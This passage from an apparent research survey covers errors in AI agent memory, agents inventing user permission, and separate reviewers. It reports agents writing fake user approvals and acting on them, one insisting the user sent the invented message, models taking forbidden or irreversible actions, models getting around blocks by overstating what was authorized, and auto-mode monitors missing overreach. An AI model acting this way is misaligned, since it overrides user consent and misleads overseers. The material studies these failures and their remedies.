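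Jiang and colleagues also had the model that built the memory look for its own errors. It checked whether the retrieved records supported its answer, then searched the other records and earlier versions. If a record seemed wrong, it finally searched the original conversation. When the model wasn't told that its answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of the cases with a distortion. When it was told only that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the way it had answered, because the record it had cited seemed to support the answer.

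In one case, the original conversation said that well-placed warehouses could cut delivery times by 20–40%, and the researchers replaced that figure in the record with "a significant amount". When asked how large the reduction was, the model answered "a significant amount". It then reviewed its answer and correctly concluded that the record supported it. A separate check found that the record gave no figure and restored the number from the original conversation.

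The complete method raised accuracy on a set of 1,711 questions from 72.7% to 75.6%. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if every record and every earlier version contains the same mistake, checking an answer against memory can only confirm that mistake.

### False claims that survive rewriting

Some agents keep a single summary and rewrite it after every action, instead of adding separate records. A correction could then remove an error completely, which is impossible when old records are never changed or deleted. But the model writes each new summary from the previous one, so the model can also repeat the error.

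*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small model acting in a simulated environment. The agent wrote in its summary that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. In its new summary, the agent corrected its location but kept the claim about the pot.

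The false claim about the pot stayed in the summary through several more rewrites, although the observations repeatedly showed that the pot was empty. The claim then became vague and finally disappeared, but the summary never stated that the pot was empty. The agent also corrected its recorded location and later got it wrong again, even though it was still in the kitchen. So correcting an error once, or dropping a false claim, doesn't show that the agent now has the right information.

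Choi and colleagues call the survival of such claims "self-consistency bias". The term is unrelated to the self-consistency method, which samples several answers and takes a vote. They chose this run after seeing what happened in it, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

The researchers also tried four additional training objectives for the model that writes the summaries. Training it to predict a reward linked to progress on the task gave the best results, raising the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0. The same model also chose the agent's actions, so the higher score doesn't show that its summaries contained fewer false claims. Testing that would require comparing the claims in many runs with what the agent observed. It would also require checking that the summaries kept the true claims, because a summary that drops most of the agent's history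 would contain fewer false claims too.

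## How can memory be built so that conclusions are not mistaken for evidence?

An agent's memory can hold both what happened during a task and what the agent concluded from it. In the payment example from Zhu and colleagues, the booking system's refusal of the travel certificate is an observation. The agent then saves the lesson "change the order of the steps and retry". That lesson is a conclusion, and it is wrong because the rules forbid that form of payment. If memory keeps only the lesson, a later session can't check it against the refusal.

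Researchers have tried discarding such lessons after use, linking them to the runs they came from, and having other models write and approve them.

### Keeping the records and discarding the lessons

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove the error, because the agent can learn it again from records of what it did while following the lesson. Suppose the agent follows the payment lesson for a month before anyone notices. Its records now include several runs in which it reordered the steps and tried the certificate again. If somebody deletes the lesson and the agent later draws new lessons from those runs, it may write much the same one again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

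Their design, anti-persistence, stores the record and outcome of every run but no lessons. In the payment example, it would work like this:

1. A customer asks to change a reservation, and the harness looks up similar past tasks.
2. Based on what worked for those tasks, the harness either shows the agent the old records directly or has a model write guidance from them. The guidance can describe successful actions, outline a strategy or warn against past failures.
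3. If the harness chooses a warning, the model reads up to five failed runs, including the one with the refused payment, and a successful run if there is one.
4. The model advises the agent to pay another way, provided it works out why the system refused the certificate.
5. After the task, the harness saves the new record and its outcome, and discards the guidance.

The agent can no longer find the old lesson, but the model still has to explain the refusal and could blame the order of the steps again. The resulting guidance would then affect the next record. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still return this way.

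The researchers tested the design with three open models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). The agents went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks before being tested on separate tasks. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent gets from memory | Tasks solved | Model calls per task |
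|---|---|---|
| Stored lessons | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Stored records and lessons | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Stored records | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Stored records or temporary guidance written from them | 59.9% | 9.3 |

The agents still solved more tasks with stored lessons than with no memory (40.6%). But adding lessons to the records made the agents perform worse on average.

Anti-persistence did best in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions used Gemma 4 31B. Storing both records and lessons did better on ScienceWorld (56.3% against 54.1%), and Reflexion, an older method in which an agent saves written reflections on its failures, did slightly better on ALFWorld (98.0% against 97.3%). Both gaps are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

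In a more direct comparison, agents used guidance for the current task and then either stored or discarded it. Discarding it worked better in all four combinations tested, but the gain ranged from 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 28 for Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld.

These results don't establish that error reproduction caused the difference. Wang and colleagues found that lessons descended from a bad lesson were more often bad in most of the settings they checked. However, they counted a lesson as bad if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it, which could also happen if agents retrieved it mainly for hard tasks.

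Discarding every lesson also loses the good ones. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. But keeping only the good lessons is hard. Success on WebShop fell from 56% to 44% when lessons selected by GPT-5.5 were permanently added to anti-persistence.

### Linking each lesson to the run behind it

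Agents can misuse good lessons as well as follow bad ones. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), Lee, Choi and colleagues collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful run and traced 52% of the failures to something in memory that the agent had followed. In 20% of all the failures, the memory was wrong. In the rest of the 52%, the agent applied a sound memory outside its scope, misread it or overlooked a better one. The model found no link to memory in the other 48%. Some of those failures were probably chance, because an agent rerun without memory also failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved.

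One wrong lesson was that a task to examine an object under a lamp ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. In one of the runs from which this lesson was drawn, the lamp had been on for several turns with a pencil beside it, but the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up. An agent that followed the lesson switched on the lamp, left a vase on the desk and declared the task done. The agent had no access to the record, which contained the evidence against the lesson.

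Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, provides that access. It would handle the refused payment as follows:

1. A model reads the failed run and writes the lesson about reordering the steps, along with a summary of why it thinks the run failed. The lesson links to the summary and the full record.
2. On a new task, the agent sees every lesson in memory and which run each came from.
3. The instructions tell the agent to open the source of any lesson that comes from a failed run, lacks necessary detail or conflicts with another lesson. The payment lesson comes from a failed run, so the agent should open its record.
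4. The agent finds the refusal but no reordered attempt that succeeded. It compares the refusal with the rules and chooses another way to pay.

The wrong lesson stays in memory, so the next agent has to notice the mistake as well.

Across eight sets of test tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with unlinked lessons and 90.2 with the same lessons linked to their sources. Most of the gain came from the lessons themselves. Links also reduced the harm from memory. Among tasks that agents usually solved without memory, they failed 6.5% with unlinked lessons and 4.5% with linked ones.

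In the simulated text worlds, agents opened past runs more often on hard tasks (44% of attempts) than on easy ones (22%). Agents with links did better than agents with unlinked lessons by 10.4 points when they opened a run because something had gone wrong or they doubted a lesson, and by 3.7 points when they had no such reason. But agents with links also did better when they opened nothing, and they reported using fewer lessons in those attempts. The instruction to check sources may therefore have made them more selective, whether or not they followed it.

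Lee and colleagues built each memory once, from runs in which the agent had no memory, so no earlier lesson could have influenced the records. In an agent that keeps learning, the record behind a lesson might come from a run that followed an earlier version of the same lesson. That record would then be much weaker evidence for the lesson.

### Having other models write and approve the lesson

Zhu and colleagues try to keep wrong lessons out of memory. They count a stored lesson as a self-confirmation trap only if it recommends or justifies something the agent did during the run that the task's rules or feedback show to be wrong. The payment lesson fits this definition. The definition excludes an accurate note that the system refused the certificate. It also excludes errors that a model introduces when writing the lesson, although these can also do harm.

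Their method, Execute–Distill–Verify (EDV), gives the work to different models:

1. Two models each attempt the reservation change twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four runs with the rules and the system's replies, then proposes one to three lessons. If one run succeeded with a gift card, the comparison suggests that the payment method caused the refusal.
3. The two models that did the task review each lesson separately.
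4. A lesson enters memory only if both approve it.

Human annotators checked the stored lessons from a set of retail tasks and found traps in 22% of them when an agent wrote about its own single run, 11% when one model compared four of its own runs, and 5% with EDV.

On average, lessons that a model drew from its own single runs barely helped an agent with new customer-service tasks. The agent solved 76.4% of the tasks without memory and 76.5% with those lessons. It solved 81.1% with lessons from one model's four runs and 85.1% with EDV.

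The researchers also tested versions with parts of the method removed, but on the same retail tasks they had used to build the memory. With the full method, the agent solved 88.6% of the tasks. It solved 87.1% without the review, and between 86.6% and 87.1% when one model filled every role, depending on the model. Lessons from comparing four runs by one model led to 86.0%, while lessons from single runs led to 82.9%. Seeing several attempts at the same task may therefore matter more than which model writes or reviews the lesson.

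The review did remove many errors. Before it, 80% of the proposed lessons were correct. Both reviewers approved 82% of the correct lessons and 12% of the wrong ones. This raised the share of correct lessons to 96.5% and multiplied the odds that a lesson was correct by about 6.8. The review also rejected the other 18% of the correct lessons. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons they tested, but the percentages would fit a pool as small as 125, of which 25 were wrong.

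The review prompt puts the company's rules and the lessons already in memory in the same field. If a wrong lesson gets into memory, a later reviewer could mistake it for a rule.

The researchers also compared keeping, removing and correcting the lesson in cases where an agent had retrieved a confirmed trap. The table shows results from 60 runs per condition.

| What happened to the wrong lesson | Runs that repeated the error | Tasks solved |
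|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Removing the lesson helped, but agents still made the error in 30% of the runs, presumably because the task itself made the error likely. A correct lesson warned them against it, which is a reason not to discard every lesson, provided that a person or a system can establish which ones are correct.

### Costs and test conditions

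No study has compared the three designs on the same tasks, and each team measured cost in a different unit.

| Design | Building the memory | Using it on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Discard lessons after use | Records only, no lessons to write | 9.3 model calls, compared with 9.5 for records alone |
| Link lessons to their sources | One model call per past run | 1.17 times the cost of unlinked lessons |
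| Have other models write and approve lessons | 1.85 times the tokens of self-written lessons | 0.79 times the tokens of working without memory |

On all three benchmarks, Llama made fewer calls with anti-persistence than with stored records alone, while Qwen made more. Few calls can also mean that an agent gave up early. With both records and lessons in memory, Llama made only 1.15 calls per ScienceWorld task and solved 7.2% of the tasks.

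EDV's 1.85 looks low for a method that runs each task four times. If the figure is right, EDV should suit a service that handles many similar requests, because the builder generates the lessons once and each later task uses fewer tokens.

WikiTrace puts every lesson in the agent's first message. That was practical because each memory came from only 38 to 54 past runs. A larger memory would need a way to select lessons, which the researchers haven't tested.

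All three studies used small benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested on 60 to 134 tasks per benchmark, and Lee and colleagues on 76 to 134 per set. Zhu and colleagues analyzed lessons in detail only for selected retail cases. They also used older open models, such as MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7. Lee and colleagues used newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3-flash, but neither is among the strongest of late 2026. Stronger models may write better lessons, so they could gain less from these designs.

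### When every piece is true but the note is wrong

All three designs rely on a model to read the original records correctly. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) tested how well models do this on 400 notes about long conversations.

The notes' citations were often incomplete. The cited passages did not support 42.5% of the notes in one collection of conversations and 51.0% in another. A wider search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of those unsupported notes. A system that checks notes only against their citations may therefore reject sound ones.

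Other notes combined true statements into a false one. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. The model wrote that she was actively building the academy with her network's support. Nothing in the conversation showed that she had started or that anyone was supporting this project.

The payment lesson could arise in the same way. Suppose the agent entered the certificate before confirming the new flight, and the system refused the certificate. A reviewer can verify both facts in the record, but they don't show that the order caused the refusal.

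Notes that combined true statements into an unsupported claim were hard to catch when those statements were spread across a conversation. In a controlled test, Qwen3-30B rejected only 8.6% of these notes when asked for an overall judgment. Depending on the checking method, it accepted 65% to 88% of them when the conversation contained the statements, but at most 10% when the researchers replaced the statements with irrelevant text of the same length. The model therefore seems to have accepted the notes because it recognised the statements in them.

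Checks before storage were weak on ordinary notes too. Of 391 notes with a clear verdict, 80% were supported by the wider conversation. Three models, checking in three ways, accepted 84% to 97% of the supported notes, but also 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones. Even the best combination multiplied the odds that a note was supported by only about 1.6, which would raise the share of supported notes in memory from 80% to 86%. The reviewers in EDV multiplied the odds by 6.8, perhaps because they worked from written rules and could compare several attempts at the same task.

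More detailed checking didn't solve the problem. When Liu and Zhao asked the models to verify four additional true details along with each supported note, Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because the additional details came from other notes on the same conversation and the passages shown to the model may not always have covered them. In a separate test, checking each part of a note individually used 2.2 times as many input tokens as one overall judgment, and Qwen detected only 29% of the unsupported relations, compared with 61% using the overall judgment.

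Rejecting a true note can do as much damage as storing a false one. In one study, when a question depended on a particular note, distorting that note raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and leaving it out raised the rate by at least 93 points. The damage would be smaller in ordinary use, because these questions isolate the effect of a single note. The study used only open models, including Llama 3.3 from 2024. Models also produced most of the reference verdicts, although human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

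### What a memory record should contain

Since neither a link nor a review can guarantee that a note is correct, a record should at least make mistakes easy to find. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, the survey by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind anti-persistence), lists what each memory should carry. It also recommends keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised memories distinct. For the payment lesson, such a record might look like this:

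| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of memory | Inference |
| Source | The booking system's refusal, with a link to the run |
| Author | The agent that tried the payment |
| Time | 3 March, after the refusal |
| How the author produced it | By guessing the cause of a failure |
| Supporting evidence | None; no reordered attempt has succeeded |
| Confidence | Low |
| Revisions | None |

A later agent could see from this record that the refusal is evidence and the advice is not. But the agent that wrote the lesson shouldn't fill in every field. The survey distinguishes links that the harness logs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent itself declares. It treats the last kind as the weakest. The harness can log which run the lesson came from, but whether the run supports the lesson is always a judgment. Labels of origin help only when they track the truth, as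 the experiments with made-up companies showed.

Existing memory products don't yet keep such records in full. None of the memory systems in the survey fully handles conflicts between memories or checks them against evidence.

The harness should also log which lessons were in the agent's context during each run. If somebody later discovers that the payment lesson is wrong, the harness can find every run where the agent saw it and exclude those runs when a model next writes lessons. This would prevent the deleted lesson from returning through those runs, but any other useful information in them would be lost too. For anti-persistence, the log would also need to include temporary guidance, because that guidance can influence a record even if the harness later discards the guidance itself.

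## Can an agent take its own suggestion for the user's permission?

An agent can mistake its own text for permission as well as for evidence. Suppose the agent finishes the invoice tool, asks the developer whether to publish it, and then writes "Yes, go ahead" itself. It takes that line for the developer's answer and publishes the tool.

An agent that takes its own suggestion for the user's permission is making a mistake about authority, so better evidence can't fix it. A test on a real invoice could show that the tool works, but not that the developer agreed to publish it. Even if an agent could predict the developer's answers correctly 99% of the time, its prediction wouldn't give it permission to publish.

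### What users have reported

The clearest account is Dwyer's (2026) *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five bad typos. It then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about the message, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" Another time, the agent failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to try the missing routes again. It then answered as Dwyer, saying that this was enough and that he would check the rest himself.

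A few months later, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collected cases from other people. One user's agent asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" (that is, save the changes to the project's history) and treated its own question as the user's approval. Another agent told itself to shut down a rented AI processor and then claimed the user had given the instruction.

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (Young and a colleague, 2026) describes the same problem in agents monitoring training runs unattended. Between checks, an agent would write a message beginning with "Human:" and obey it, sometimes by changing how it monitored the run. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

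In a case that a reader added to their post, the agent asked whether to commit some work and update a project file. After a notice arrived that a background task had finished, the agent wrote a detailed "yes" to both questions and started work. The user interrupted and said, "I didn't type that". The agent agreed that the message wasn't the user's and said it had changed nothing. This is better than arguing, as Dwyer's agent did, but it doesn't show that the agent could have detected the problem without being told.

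The problem also occurs outside Claude Code. In a bug report from May 2026, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes an agent, running on Opus 4.7, that offered three options. The words "I choose B" then appeared in Chinese, with a time stamp and the tags that Cursor puts around a user's request. The user hadn't sent this message, but the agent responded as if they had.

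### How often it happens

These accounts don't show how often agents invent permission. They are also a biased sample because, as Dwyer points out, people may notice only when an agent allows itself to do something bad.

Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Neither the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) nor the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists a test for invented user messages in its contents. The Opus 5 card does describe a related problem, in which the model sometimes took forbidden or potentially irreversible actions during training without checking with the user. In a milder case, a user asked only for an explanation of some code. The model noticed a bug in its own earlier work, considered asking whether to fix it, and then fixed it without asking. It told the user what it had done and offered to undo it, and didn't claim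 to have had permission.

Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs, which could include more than user messages. Anthropic's internal monitoring also found the model getting around blocks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, and some in which it launched other agents with permission checks turned off, made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

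That figure would be less reassuring if few outputs raised a question of permission. If only one output in 1,000 did, 0.01% of all outputs would be a tenth of those. A useful measurement would count how often an agent asks the user a question and then answers it itself.

### How a model can tell who is speaking

The harness labels turns by inserting markers into one continuous stream of text. Besides the user, assistant and tool roles, the labels include a system role for the operator of the application. Another marker shows where each turn ends. When the model produces this marker, the harness normally stops it and waits for new input.

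Models can also write the user's part, because developers first train them to continue all kinds of text, including conversations, and an answer naturally follows a question. The markers and later training usually keep a model to its own part. But "Human:" in ordinary letters isn't a marker, so a harness that stops the model only at markers won't stop it there.

The user role also covers more than what a person types. In Anthropic's API, tool results arrive in messages with the user role, although they are labeled as tool results. When one agent delegates a task to another, the first agent's instruction becomes the second agent's user message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that the task then looks fully authorized, so Claude Code checks the task before delegating it.

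### Three possible causes

The harness may mislabel a message. Dwyer initially suspected this because his agent was so sure that he had written the message. Anthropic fixed one such fault, in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and other online services as keyboard input, so these messages could approve a pending action. Cursor's staff confirmed that their software sometimes inserted a request to continue after the agent had finished its reply.

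In those two cases, the software supplied the text. A harness could mislabel a reply about Dwyer's typos, but it probably didn't write it. Readers also told Dwyer about similar problems with other interfaces and models, which led him to question his first explanation.

The second possibility is that the model writes the user's reply. Cursor's staff confirmed that their agent sometimes repeated the tags around user requests. They had reduced the unwanted requests to continue but were still working on the repeated tags. Anthropic changed Claude Code's notices about background tasks to state that no human input has occurred, so that agents don't act on approvals they have made up. This fits the case in which the invented "yes" followed such a notice. The notice may give the model another turn before the user has answered its question, and the model then supplies the answer.

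The model may also misread a correct label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models infer who is speaking. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the role of each piece of text. The training examples placed the same web text under five different role labels, so the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

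The researchers then applied the probe to a short gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows how strongly passages of the model's reasoning registered as its own reasoning.

| Labels on the conversation | Average probability of "own reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Everything labeled as the user's | 85% |

Even when everything carried the user label, those passages registered as the user's only 2% of the time, so style outweighed the label. "Yes, please commit" may likewise register as a user's message wherever it appears, because it sounds like one. However, the experiment didn't test replies that an agent had invented, or any Claude model.

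Some models can use role labels to recognize their own messages when style gives no clue. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 open models who had written it. In 13 models, the internal activations differed between the assistant version and the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify which messages were theirs, but none of the other 12 could.

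The researchers then edited the activations that marked a message as the model's own. All six models they edited stopped claiming their own messages when the mark was removed, and became more likely to claim a user's message when it was added there. The models therefore appear to use this mark to recognize their own messages. How well a model recognized its messages was unrelated to its score on a graduate-level science test, which suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily be better at it.

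Both studies included gpt-oss-20b, which could identify its own messages when the text was the same in every role but relied more on style than on the role label when the two conflicted. An invented approval creates this conflict because the agent's turn contains words that sound like the user's, so asking the agent whether the user approved something is a poor check.

These causes can combine. A model may write the reply, and then either the harness mislabels it or the model misreads the correct label. A log of what the harness sent to the model would help distinguish these cases. If the invented reply is in a user turn, the harness put it there. If it is in an assistant turn and the agent still attributes it to the user, the model misread the label. Comparing such logs could also show whether the problem is more common when a conversation nearly fills the context, as some users suspect.

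A reader of Young's post raised the more worrying possibility that a model could invent a user who allows it to skip a test, so that it no longer has to choose between obeying the user and getting a high score in training. But the reported cases don't require this explanation. The invented "I choose B" had no obvious benefit for the agent, and a model could have produced it simply by continuing the conversation.

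### Stretching real permission

An agent can also exceed its authority without inventing a message. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the user has approved a cancellation, but the agent has chosen which job to cancel. Anthropic gives this example in describing auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, approves or blocks Claude Code's actions.

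That second model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it accepted a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the request didn't clearly authorize. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

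### Keeping consent outside the conversation

The most direct remedy is to ensure that an invented "yes" has no effect. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or changes files, using a separate prompt that text in the conversation can't answer. Dwyer had been running his agents with such prompts turned off.

Users accept 93% of permission prompts and may stop reading them closely. Auto mode shows fewer prompts by having the second model decide. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results, so it never sees an approval the agent invents in its own turn. It does see the approval if the harness has labeled it as the user's, so this protection depends on correct labels. The second model became worse at judging actions that exceeded the user's wishes when Anthropic also showed it the agent's prose and the tool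 results.

Willison (2026) describes a stricter design for an agent that works with Datasette, a tool for exploring databases. When the agent asks a question, it pauses until the user answers, and the software stores the answer in a database. Before the agent can save a database query, the user sees the full query, its name and where it will go, and must click "Yes".

A fuller consent record could work like this for the invoice tool:

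1. The agent proposes one exact action, such as publishing the tool to a named server.
2. The harness shows the action to the developer and pauses.
3. If the developer clicks "Yes", the harness records who approved the action, which version of the files it covers and when the approval expires.
4. Before publishing, the harness compares the command and the files with the record. If either has changed, it asks again.
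5. The harness cancels the approval after one use or when it expires.

Pausing, storing answers and showing the exact content are documented practices. Checking the file version and giving every approval an expiry time are proposals. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* recommends telling the model when a standing permission ends. This is weaker than having the harness check for expiry, because the model could overlook the notice.

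Recent versions of Claude Code protect some approvals better. According to Anthropic (2026), since October 30 users can't approve a previously blocked action unless they can read it in full. Since November 9, in one of its cloud products, a type of automatic script can no longer replace a user's answer to the agent's question. But the November 9 release lets add-ons that Claude writes turn on in auto mode without asking the user, and their tool calls no longer raise permission prompts, though rules that forbid an action still apply. A user who chooses auto mode has arguably agreed to this in general, but not to any particular add-on.

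### Preserving who said what

Anthropic advises developers to put notices from the harness in separate system messages, because models treat user messages as coming from the person using the application. For two of its models, it also tells developers never to put a notice and the user's words in the same block of text. User messages still contain some machine text under this practice, because tool results are sent inside them. Moving all machine text to system messages would be worse, because models give system messages more authority than user messages.

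The stored history needs protection too. *Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, warns that agents trust their message history. It advises developers to build that history in their own application and store it where only the application can write. Claude Code's auto mode has a rule against tampering with the files that record a session.

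Summaries that record who said what are still a proposal. A summary that says "publication approved" doesn't show whether the developer or the agent approved it, just as a memory note can lose its source. The harness could copy approvals from the consent record and have the model summarize only the rest. The Cursor user similarly proposed that anything resembling a user's message in a summary, log or agent's reply be treated as plain text.

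### When nobody answers

An unanswered question shouldn't count as consent, and several systems already follow this rule. Willison's agent waits for an answer. Claude Code has an optional setting that denies an action instead of waiting for approval, so the agent can continue with other work. If auto mode blocks an agent repeatedly and no one is available to ask, the harness ends the process. Anthropic also lets developers block an action when the software that should check it fails.

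Such rules cover actions that need approval, but an invented answer can do harm even when no such action follows. In the flight search, the agent's reply to itself ended the task early, so there was no action for a permission prompt to block. Willison's approach of pausing on every unanswered question would help there if the agent asks through the tool that triggers the pause. If the agent writes the question as ordinary text, the harness may fail to detect it and keep running.

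## Does a separate reviewer break the loop?

Teams often add a separate reviewer to keep an agent from endorsing its own work. For the invoice tool, the developer could paste the code into a new conversation with the same model, send it to another company's model, or give a reviewer a real invoice and let it run the code. If no model involved has learned that scandate puts the month first, only running the code on the invoice would reveal it.

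### What can be separated

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes several ways a reviewer can be independent of the writer. The table adapts that list, adds the reviewer's access to evidence, and relates each kind of separation to the three causes of repeated error: missing knowledge, leniency and lost origin.

| What is separate | Cause it could remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
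| The conversation | Leniency, because the work no longer appears in the model's own turn | The same model still lacks the same knowledge |
| The model | Leniency, and missing knowledge if the second model knows more | Mistakes that both models make |
| The information given | Some lost origin, because notes such as "scandate confirmed" don't reach the reviewer | A reviewer without the user's request can't tell whether the work meets it |
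| Knowledge of earlier verdicts | Some lost origin, because the reviewer can't copy a verdict it hasn't seen | Two reviewers can still make the same mistake |
| The evidence the reviewer gathers | Missing knowledge, and lost origin if the reviewer goes back to the source | The reviewer may choose the wrong check |

A team can withhold too much information from a separate reviewer. The function that turned "3-5" into pages 3 and 4 is wrong only because the developer wanted the last page included, so a reviewer who sees the code without that request has no reason to object.

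### Song's 900 reviews

Song tested several of these separations on 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In dedicated sessions, the same model planted five errors in each piece, ranging from false facts to missing functions. Song then compared ten kinds of review, running each kind in three sessions per piece, for a total of 900 sessions. A program checked the problems each review reported against the 150 planted errors.

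The main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors that the review finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When Claude reviewed only the finished work in a new session, it reported 4.5 problems on average, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. That gives a precision of 31%, a recall of 28% and an F1 of about 29%. Reporting everything lowers precision and reporting only one obvious error lowers recall, so a reviewer can't get a high F1 either way.

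The table gives averages across sessions, so the F1 values differ slightly from what the formula gives for the average precision and recall.

| Reviewer and what it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the session that produced the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, reviewing a second time in that session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, new session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
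| Claude, new session, work and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4, work and request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work and request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work and request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

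Moving the review to a new session raised F1 by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 scored higher still, but its lead over Claude in a new session wasn't significant either. Of the nine alternatives to Claude's new-session review, only the second review in the original session differed significantly from it. With 30 pieces of work, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so these results don't show that the other reviews were equally good.

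Three of the four models had higher F1 without the request, and GPT-5.4 did about equally well either way. Claude's difference wasn't significant, and Song did not test the differences for the outside models. These differences probably don't justify hiding the request in practice. The planted errors were faults in finished work, many of them visible in the work itself, whereas an agent that misreads a request may produce work with no internal fault.

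### A claim that shrank under audit

Song had earlier made a stronger claim for fresh sessions. The first version of *Cross-Context Review*, from March 2026, used the same 30 pieces and reported an F1 of 28.6% for fresh-session review and 24.5% for same-session review. It also reported that the fresh session scored highest in all three runs.

Song later re-examined the records and published a correction. In the third run of same-session review, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output, and excluded the run. The claim about the ranking was also false:

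| Run | Fresh session, F1 | Same session, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2% | 25.7% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 19.4% (excluded) |

The original significance test used only the first run, where the fresh session did much better. Averaged over all available runs, the difference is still significant with the doubtful run (p = 0.043), but not without it (p = 0.26).

After the audit, a second review in the same session still scored lower. But the prompt for that review instructed the model to focus on parts it hadn't mentioned before. This may partly explain the low score, because a model following that instruction could leave out errors it had already reported.

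The remaining data have problems too. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, so Song treats them as unverified. The matching program could credit a review for naming the right line even if it described the wrong fault, and it counted a correct report of an unplanted error as a false alarm. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, but the program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions, so it may have undercounted their findings. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which directory it used. It may therefore have had access to the answer files, though its reports never mentioned them.

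### Why placement changes ratings more than findings

Khullar and colleagues found that a patch's place in the conversation strongly affected its ratings, whereas Song found almost no benefit from a new session. At least three differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

The tasks were different. A model that rates a patch can notice a fault and still give the patch 8 out of 10. Song's prompt instead asked the model to list specific problems under five headings, with a location and a reason for each problem, so even a lenient model had to look for faults.

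The two studies may also have differed in where the work appeared. The effect Khullar and colleagues measured depended on the work appearing in the model's own turn. Song's specified prompts put the full text of the work in the user's message, even in the same-session condition. Song couldn't confirm which prompts the Claude sessions actually received, so this explanation is uncertain.

Finally, the model was judging mistakes it had planted in other sessions, not ones it had just made. Self-attribution bias is often weaker when a model judges prewritten material than when it judges its own latest output.

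Song's data on overlap also suggest that a new session changes what a model approves more than what it can detect. Song measured overlap as the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number either found. Overlap was 60% between a fresh-session and a same-session review by Claude, compared with 52% between two fresh-session reviews and 62% between two same-session reviews. Changing the session therefore had no clear effect on which errors Claude found.

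A team has good reason to ask a new session whether to merge a patch, but less reason to expect it to find faults that the old session missed.

### What a second model adds

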